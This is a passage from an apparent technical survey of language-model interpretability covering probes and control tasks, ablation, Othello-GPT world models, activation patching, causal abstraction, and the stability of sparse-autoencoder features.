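A probe is a trained model too, so it may have learned the property itself instead of finding it in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this with a control task. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "bus" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

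A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Because the larger probe did almost as well on random labels, its accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its score on the random labels to 80.6% while barely lowering its score on the real ones.

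Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that word identity is easier to read there.

The control also has a weakness, because a probe can look up a word's random label only if the activations identify the word. A high control score is therefore partly due to the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had this problem with a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels. That score made the probe look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

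A control also has to account for any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

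Controls of this kind test whether the activations hold the property. They cannot reveal that the output ignores it, as it ignores h₁.

### Removing a property

One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the last layer's vectors, removed the directions it used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than guessing the most common label. For coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, this took 22 rounds. Removing only the first classifier's directions would have left much of the property in place. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns against this mistake: "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

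Deleting directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions for comparison. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
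| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase far more often than the 59% expected from guessing, yet BERT predicted words just as well after that information was removed. Parts of speech were equally easy to decode, but removing them greatly reduced its accuracy. When the team gave the model the correct coarse labels and retrained its output step, accuracy recovered fully, so the loss came from removing information that those labels can replace.

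The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them at random also leaves the model almost unable to predict anything.

These figures are for words that BERT could see in its input. Phrase boundaries mattered a little when BERT predicted hidden words, which was its training task. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The experiment also removed properties only from the last layer, after earlier layers may already have used them, and removed only what a linear classifier could find.

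An unchanged output doesn't prove that a model never uses a property, either. Makelov and colleagues point to evidence that later components of a language model can compensate when an earlier one is disabled.

### A model of Othello

In a board game, unlike in natural language, anyone can work out the true state from the moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

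In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of moves, with one arbitrary token per square, and no information about the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorised games, the team trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

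They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network, compared with 26.2% on an untrained one.

"Emergent World Representations" tested whether its Othello model used the board state that a probe could read from it. Each test changed one square by adjusting the activations at the latest move, from the middle layers onwards, until the probe reported the altered board. The paper then compared the legal moves on that board with the same number of the model's most probable moves and counted the mismatches. The model averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

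On boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the more impressive result because the training data contained no continuations of such boards, so the model must have some general way of working out the legal moves from the contents of the squares.

A probe with a hidden layer might still compute part of the answer itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed this worry by changing the labels from black and white to "mine" (the discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's discs). Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy for these labels but only about 75% for colour. Working out a disc's colour from whether it is "mine" also requires knowing whose turn it is. Combining the two has the same form as checking whether two bits differ, which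 no weighted sum can do.

The new labels also let Nanda and colleagues edit the residual stream more simply, by adding a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing one left 0.02.

The encoding is an abstraction because it records which discs are mine and which are yours but not which of us is black, and only the first affects the legal moves. If a line of your discs lies between one of mine and an empty square, I can play on that square whether I am black or white. A network that stored colours would need one version of this rule for black's moves and another for white's.

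### Many local rules

The model uses a board, but some of its predictions may not depend on one. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the probes got the whole board right with the first layer where the model's top moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when the probes had to get only 90% of the board right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

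When few empty squares are left, most of them may be playable, so a cruder rule could be enough. But editing the board late in the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to have more than one way to reach its answer. The second claim holds throughout the game, but the third is only partly true.

The model's method for working out the board is also less tidy than the board itself. A person would start from the opening position and update it after each move. An eight-layer transformer cannot make up to 60 such updates in sequence, so at every move it has to reconstruct the board from the list of moves so far. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, found in earlier work, that follows a rule about particular squares. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts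 the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree with at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, these trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). Replacing these 913 neurons with their trees hardly affected the model's accuracy, whereas deleting the neurons reduced it sharply.

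They also tested individual rules. A square can become playable through several patterns, such as a diagonal or a row. The team disabled the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different one did. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The neurons therefore contribute to the patterns that their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the first group the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must support it too. Singh and colleagues also cite work on circuits that track changes of ownership across moves and do not follow such rules.

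Othello-GPT therefore has an abstract state, but much of the computation around it consists of rules for particular squares and patterns. The definition of a causal state covers only which histories lead to the same predictions, not how a network computes them. In practice, how it computes them probably matters, because a collection of local rules can fail on histories that were rare in training. Models trained on championship games show some of this weakness. The best probe of Li and colleagues' model was wrong on 9.4% of squares, or about six per board, and Vafa and colleagues' model failed the merging test.

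*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%, compared with at most about 0.2% if the errors on each move were independent.

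The paper's main evidence for a shared picture of the board is that a linear map can bring one model's final vectors close to another's. On random games, the average cosine similarity after fitting on matched positions was between 0.74 and 0.93 (1 means that the vectors point the same way). This seems weaker evidence than the earlier probes and edits, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Models that make similar predictions also tend to have final vectors related by a linear map, whether or not they compute a board along the way. The experiments show that learning the legal moves does not depend on one architecture, but they do not test whether the other models use a board, because Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the activations.

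### Planning a rhyme

The best-known interventions on large models come from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's production models. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, made of 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any given text. They used it to trace which features contributed to an output. Because the substitute only approximates the model, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by editing the original model.

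In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them and activated a feature for "green", the model became likely to end the line with "green". The same edit at any other token had no effect. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

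The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features promoted "like", which prepares for a comparison with an animal. Suppressing those features made the model produce a different word there that led towards "habit". Hanna and Ameisen seldom found this kind of preparation in the open Qwen3 models.

The first word of a line depends very little on its last word, so representing "rabbit" at the line break hardly helps the model predict the next token. The activations there still hold information about text further ahead, and the model uses it. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained further after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting the next token was enough to produce the planning.

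Another experiment in the same study tests abstraction more directly. The model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" also worked across languages. The model had evidently represented the three prompts in a shared form, though they had no words in common, and kept track of the language separately so that it could answer in the right one.

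The merging was incomplete. Of 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified traces. English also seemed to be a default. The successes are also a selected sample, because the team estimates that the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Edits that open an unused path

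Many of these experiments use activation patching. Researchers run a model on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If they copy only the part that lies along a direction v, a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

where a is the activation from the source run and b is the one it alters.

In the toy network, a source input of 5 gives a = (5, 0, 5), and a target input of 3 gives b = (3, 0, 3). If v points halfway between h₁ and h₂, the formula adds 1 to both h₁ and h₂ in b. This gives (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2·1 + 3 = 5. The patch has changed the target's output to the source's, so v appears to carry the input to the output. But h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is always zero without the patch. The patch used the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to switch on h₂, a path the network never uses.

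Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and it had to name the recipient, "Mary". Earlier research had found that a signal about the order of the names passes through certain attention heads, and that the feed-forward network in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to search for a single direction that, when patched, would reverse the model's preference between the two names. They searched first in that feed-forward network and then in the residual stream.

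The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the preference reverses on average. The last row leaves out the part of the direction that lies in the null space, the directions that the next step maps to zero. In the feed-forward network, 3,072 hidden values produce 768 output values, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output.

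| Patch | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| One learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 14% | 128% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward network appeared to have a far larger effect than patching the whole layer, but most of that effect vanished after removing the direction's null-space part, which cannot influence the output. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal. Removing the null-space part and patching the whole component for comparison therefore both help detect effects that run through paths the model does not normally use.

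*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) applies the second check to learned edits in general. It points out that even in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider their direction genuine, patching the direction had a larger effect (141%) than patching everything (124%). Some of a successful edit's effect may therefore come from the search for a direction that works.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as an unused path. One can also describe the toy network as having three paths, which contribute x, −x and x to the output. The direction v carries the first, which the second normally cancels, so the third produces the output. Patching v alone breaks the cancellation. On that description, v was active all along. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy example, where it amounts to rotating the coordinates, but find it implausible that so many layers of a real model would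 contain pairs that cancel exactly. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a 2024 reply arguing that such effects can still be meaningful.

### Edits outside the normal range

No input to the toy network produces the hidden values (4, 1, 3), because h₂ is always zero and h₁ always equals h₃. Editing a language model can likewise put it in a state it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. In the experiment with opposites, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the "synonym" features to about six times their natural strength.

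Limiting the size of the edit doesn't solve this. The patch in the toy network moves the hidden values by a distance of 1.4, only half the distance between the two natural states. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a patch along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two activations, but can still switch on an unused path. Copying the complete activation from a real run is safer because the model has produced that activation before, though perhaps not in combination with the rest of the new run.

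Another control is to make an equally strong edit that should have no effect. Elazar and colleagues' random directions are one example, and steering the poem at tokens other than the line break is another. If the "green" feature simply pushed the model towards the word "green", the position of the edit should have mattered less.

Experiments sometimes use an abnormal state on purpose. Li and colleagues deliberately chose impossible Othello boards, and their model produced the moves that the rules would allow on them. A broken model could have produced almost any list of moves.

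### Mappings that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction is the usual standard for showing that a network carries out a particular algorithm, and not only that it uses a particular property. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by first computing s = a + b and then s + c. The value of s is 3 for the input (1, 2, 4) and 8 for the input (5, 3, 6). Replacing 3 with 8 in the first calculation gives 8 + 4 = 12. If some part of the network plays the role of s, copying that part's activations from the second run into the first should also make the network output 12.

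To run the test, researchers need a mapping from activations to the variables of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. Roughly, this is because a transformer's activations almost always identify its input, so an unrestricted mapping could recover the three numbers, compute s itself, and then pick whichever activation makes the network output 12. The network would then pass the test without adding a and b.

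Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear mappings. This restriction is sensible, but it assumes that networks encode their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that without some assumption of this kind, there is no principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. A linear mapping can also miss a variable if the researcher describes it in the wrong terms, as the linear probes for black and white did in Othello.

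The remedies resemble those for probes. Researchers can choose the type of mapping before they see the results, test it on inputs they did not use to fit it, and apply the same procedure to an untrained network. If the untrained network matches the algorithm equally well, the match comes from the mapping, not from training. The simplest edits are the least open to this objection. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for one square, and because a fixed vector cannot compute which moves have become legal, Othello-GPT must have computed them.

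## Whether learned features are stable units

Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc's color in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board because they knew from the game what to look for. Researchers don't have a list of the distinctions a language model makes in ordinary text, so they usually train a second network to extract candidate features, as Lindsey and colleagues did with 30 million features, and then work out what each one responds to. The results are evidence about the model's abstractions only if the model, not the method, determines which features are found.

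### Why a concept might be a direction

A transformer's output step gives one reason to expect features that are directions. The model scores each token by multiplying its final vector z by an output vector u that belongs to the token. For the French and English words for "the", this gives

log [ p(le) / p(the) ] = z · (u(le) − u(the))

If a passage turns out to be in French, the odds of "le" over "the" must rise, so the change in z must have a positive component along u(le) − u(the). Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects on the log-odds add, just as the outputs of successive layers add in a residual stream.

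Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, turn this intuition into a theorem. In their model of text, hidden concepts such as language, topic and tense take discrete values and generate both the context x and the next token. For a perfect predictor, and under some further conditions,

z ≈ A · log P(c | x) + b

Here log P(c | x) lists, for each combination of concept values, the logarithm of the probability that an ideal reader would give it after reading the context. A and b are the same for every context, so the final vector is a linear function of a belief, much as in the experiments with hidden Markov models, except that it uses the logarithms of the probabilities.

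Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.99 that "king" refers to a man, and 0.01 that "queen" does. Replacing "king" with "queen" then changes the log odds by about 13 bits. If replacing "man" with "woman" changes them by the same amount, and nothing else about the belief changes in either case, z moves by the same vector both times. This would explain the old observation that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" resembles the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as well as why a linear probe can detect the concept and why adding a fixed vector can change it.

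The theorem relies on a restrictive model of text. It assumes that once the concepts are fixed, the context provides no further information about the next token, so anything in the context that helps prediction has to count as a concept, including Omar's name. The theorem therefore can't show that the concepts are ones a person would recognise. The approximation also requires that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the tokens used in the proof imply nearly the same probabilities for those concepts. But A is built from the differences between these probabilities, so bringing them closer together reduces the error but also tends to shrink the term the theorem keeps.

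*I Predict Therefore I Am* describes the linear map A as invertible in its conference abstract. A has a row for every coordinate of z and a column for every combination of concept values. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have about a billion combinations, while z has a few thousand coordinates, so A cannot be invertible in that case. In general, different beliefs can lead to the same final vector.

Liu and colleagues tested real models using word pairs that differ in one of 27 binary concepts. In the Llama 2 and Pythia families, a probe trained on one concept pointed along the difference between the two words in that concept's pairs, and much less along the differences for other concepts. This fits the theorem, but a probe trained to separate two groups of vectors tends to point from one group to the other anyway.

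### Circles and curves

A single direction works well for representing a property that is present or absent, or present to some degree. It works less well for the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle, so that Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature with several dimensions can be split into simpler ones. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together, and irreducible otherwise. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and breeds of dog in the second.

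They found a circle for the days of the week in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day a lies near the point

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

in some plane within the activations. To see whether models use the circle, they gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The team then moved the activation for the named day to another day's point on the circle, and set everything outside that plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions, about as many as guessing would get right. A model can therefore arrange the days in a circle without being able to calculate with them.

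A circle lies in a plane, so linear methods can still find it, but no single direction can represent it. The circle also looks like a continuous scale, which Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved an activation in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. Activations in later layers hardly changed near each day but changed abruptly between days. Engels and colleagues had found that putting "very early on" before a day shifts its position towards the previous day, as if the circle measured time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an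 equally large push in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

Uncertain prompts didn't produce activations between two days either, which they would have if the model stored its belief as a mixture of the two. After prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed near one day or the other and moved towards the centre of the circle as the prompt became less certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They also cite work showing that correlations in the training text can produce such circles by themselves.

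Counting is a better example of a continuous feature. Source code, old emails and court rulings often break lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text has to estimate when a line is full, though it sees only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 characters since the last line break follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. A linear probe still recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that a model stores a feature along one direction.

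Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. A separate direction for every count would take up too much of the residual stream, while a single straight line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. To detect the end of a line, attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it matches the curve for the line width at a certain offset. The match is strongest when a particular number of characters remains. Replacing the activation in only those six dimensions with values typical of another count changed whether the model broke the line.

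This is a clear case of abstraction in a large model. Two unfinished lines of equal length have nearly the same position on the curve even if they share no words, and the model uses that position to predict the next token. Someone who assumed that every concept is a direction would not find this feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model can store more features than its activations have dimensions if the features' directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo it. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths, a, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

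a = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂a + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and together these columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, with weight λ, so that most features stay at zero. TopK, a popular variant, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. After training, researchers collect the texts on which each feature is most active and have a language model describe what those texts have in common. They score the description by how well another model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

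The loss doesn't include the language model's predictions, and its penalty on activity can favour the wrong units. Suppose a network uses one coordinate for blue and another for square, and some blue square gives the activation (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs it with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. Adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) allows the same reconstruction with a single strength of 5, which lowers the penalty to 5λ. The loss therefore favours a "blue square" feature, although the network stored the colour and the shape separately.

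Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use this kind of example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to explain what happens as dictionaries grow. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a larger dictionary has room for a separate feature for each of the nine combinations.

### Different seeds and larger dictionaries

If a dictionary's features were the model's own units, retraining the dictionary from a different random start should produce the same features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by pairing the features of two dictionaries so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its counterpart's.

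Two runs that each learned 32,768 features from one layer of the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of them. Two runs that each learned 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features from any one run appeared in none of the others. Runs that learned more features overlapped less. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a single run misses features a person would find meaningful.

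Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They moved features one by one from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated information it already had. Many of these were finer versions of existing features, and some resembled several existing features at once.

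Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. So the small dictionaries are incomplete, and the features in large ones can be divided further. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and doubt that any size gives the true list of features. The same doubt applies to every result that relies on one dictionary, including Levinson's search for belief geometry in Gemma-2-9B.

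### Random networks and simple baselines

Readable features may not require a trained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. In the larger models, descriptions of these features scored about as well as descriptions of features from the trained models. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

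One explanation is that text is already sparse. The word "serendipitous" is rare, for example, and even a random network produces a distinct signal whenever it occurs, so a feature that detects this word is easy to find and describe. But Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in random models they mostly responded to only one or a few. An easily described feature is therefore poor evidence of abstraction, and it is better evidence if the feature responds to many different words for the same reason.

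In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. One baseline kept the dictionary directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder. A third let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or above. The baselines scored close to ordinary autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well feature descriptions worked, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits.

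The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because training can still change its vectors substantially. A vector of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can have a component of length 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to that starting value. Even so, the usual scores evidently don't distinguish a discovered dictionary from a largely arbitrary one.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four kinds of autoencoder on synthetic 100-dimensional activations, built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each kind reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Average reconstruction, like average pretraining loss, can be good even when performance on rare cases is poor.

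A dictionary might still be useful even if its units are partly arbitrary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, to test whether adding probes built on sparse-autoencoder features to five ordinary probing methods improved results. They expected the features to help most when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts, but they found no consistent gain in any of these settings. They do not rule out other uses. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts that nobody has named, and this comparison hardly tests that use because a probe starts with a named concept.

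### What survives a change of seed

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders with different random seeds on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

This rate is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's, probably because the dictionaries were smaller, the model and the kind of layer were different, and a match required only similar decoder vectors. The result may not hold for the dictionaries of millions of features that researchers train on large models.

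The stable features also mattered more for GPT-2's predictions. Removing some of them from the reconstruction fed back into GPT-2 increased its loss far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions mentioned word fragments for 39% of unstable features but 11% of stable ones, which more often concerned phrases or meanings. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Unlike Heap and colleagues' description scores, stability therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones.

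Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered a similar space from run to run, so they weren't pure noise. A made-up example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions shows how this can happen. Twenty of the features shared a single plane, and these reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. Each run recovered the plane but divided it into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

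*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a related explanation based on curved features. A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve with a small fixed group of directions that spans the space around it, or with many features that each cover one stretch. The ten features for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku are of the second kind. One is active between roughly 35 and 55 characters, the next between 45 and 65, and so on. Different runs can place the stretches differently and describe the same curve equally well.

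Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders mix the two solutions in practice, splitting some stretches of the curve too finely and covering others several times. That would also explain why pushing a model's activations along one feature's direction often works badly, since a straight path soon leaves the curve. They recommend looking for groups of features that tend to be active together, or to exclude one another, and treating each group as the unit.

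Features with similar directions don't necessarily have similar effects, either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the image model DINOv2, recommends also checking whether removing each of two matched features changes the output in the same way. The share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

Together, the 2026 results suggest that the regions of activation space that sparse autoencoders find are properties of the trained model, as are many of the common features. But the number of features and the exact boundaries between them depend heavily on the dictionary. A claim such as "the model has a feature for Einstein" should therefore come with evidence that other dictionaries find the same feature, as well as the causal tests described earlier.

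### Do different models reach the same abstractions?

If abstractions come from the structure of the data, separately trained models should arrive at similar ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that they do, and that their representations converge more closely on a shared statistical model of the world as the models become more capable. The name compares text and images to the shadows in Plato's cave, because both would be partial records of the same reality.

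Huh and colleagues compared networks with different dimensions by listing, for each item, the items with the closest vectors in each network and measuring how much the two lists overlapped. For captioned pictures, the language model processed the captions and the vision model processed the pictures. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

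Some convergence between language models is expected, because models that make similar next-token predictions tend to have linearly related final vectors. Agreement between text models and image models is more surprising, because they predict different things.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate text embeddings from one model's space to another's without any examples of the same text in both. The translated vectors reached cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the second model's own embeddings of the same texts. This would be very unlikely to work unless the two spaces had similar shapes. However, these models had learned to place related texts close together, so their spaces are more likely to have similar shapes than those of models that only predict the next token.

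Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity measures rise with the width and depth of the networks even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that networks come to place the same items near each other, which is a weaker form of shared abstraction than a shared overall geometry.

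None of these comparisons shows how a network computes its groupings. *The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that produce the same picture but were made in different ways. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and the program made small random changes to the networks that generated them. The researchers trained the other network by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture.

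In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth without disturbing the rest of the face. In the trained network, comparable changes mostly distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. No single part of that network represented a property such as the skull's symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation fractured, because one regularity is spread over separate pieces, and entangled, because unrelated properties affect one another. They suggest that large models may have the same defect, and that it would harm creativity and learning even where ordinary test scores are good.

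The experiment shows that a network can produce a perfect output even when its internal representations are disorganized. It is doubtful how far this applies to language models, because a network that has to draw only one skull gains nothing by representing symmetry as a general rule, whereas a language model processes the same regularities in millions of contexts and has too little capacity to store each case separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares features for "small" and "opposite" across three languages, which suggests that it unifies at least some of these regularities. Othello-GPT seems closer to the skull network's fractured representation, since it has many separate rules for particular squares even though it was trained on 20 million games.

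## Whether better prediction brings greater ability

Pretraining rewards a network only for predicting text, but people use language models to classify documents, write programs and prove theorems. A state learned for prediction will help with such a task if the task's answer depends on the same distinctions that affect later tokens.

Suppose an engineer reading the network program's log wants to know, after each line, whether the program has hit an error. Any state that predicts the rest of the log well separates the two cases, so a few labelled examples are enough to identify which one is the error. Another engineer wants to know whether the digits of the last random key have an even sum. Nothing later in the log depends on that, so a state that keeps only predictive information can't provide the answer.

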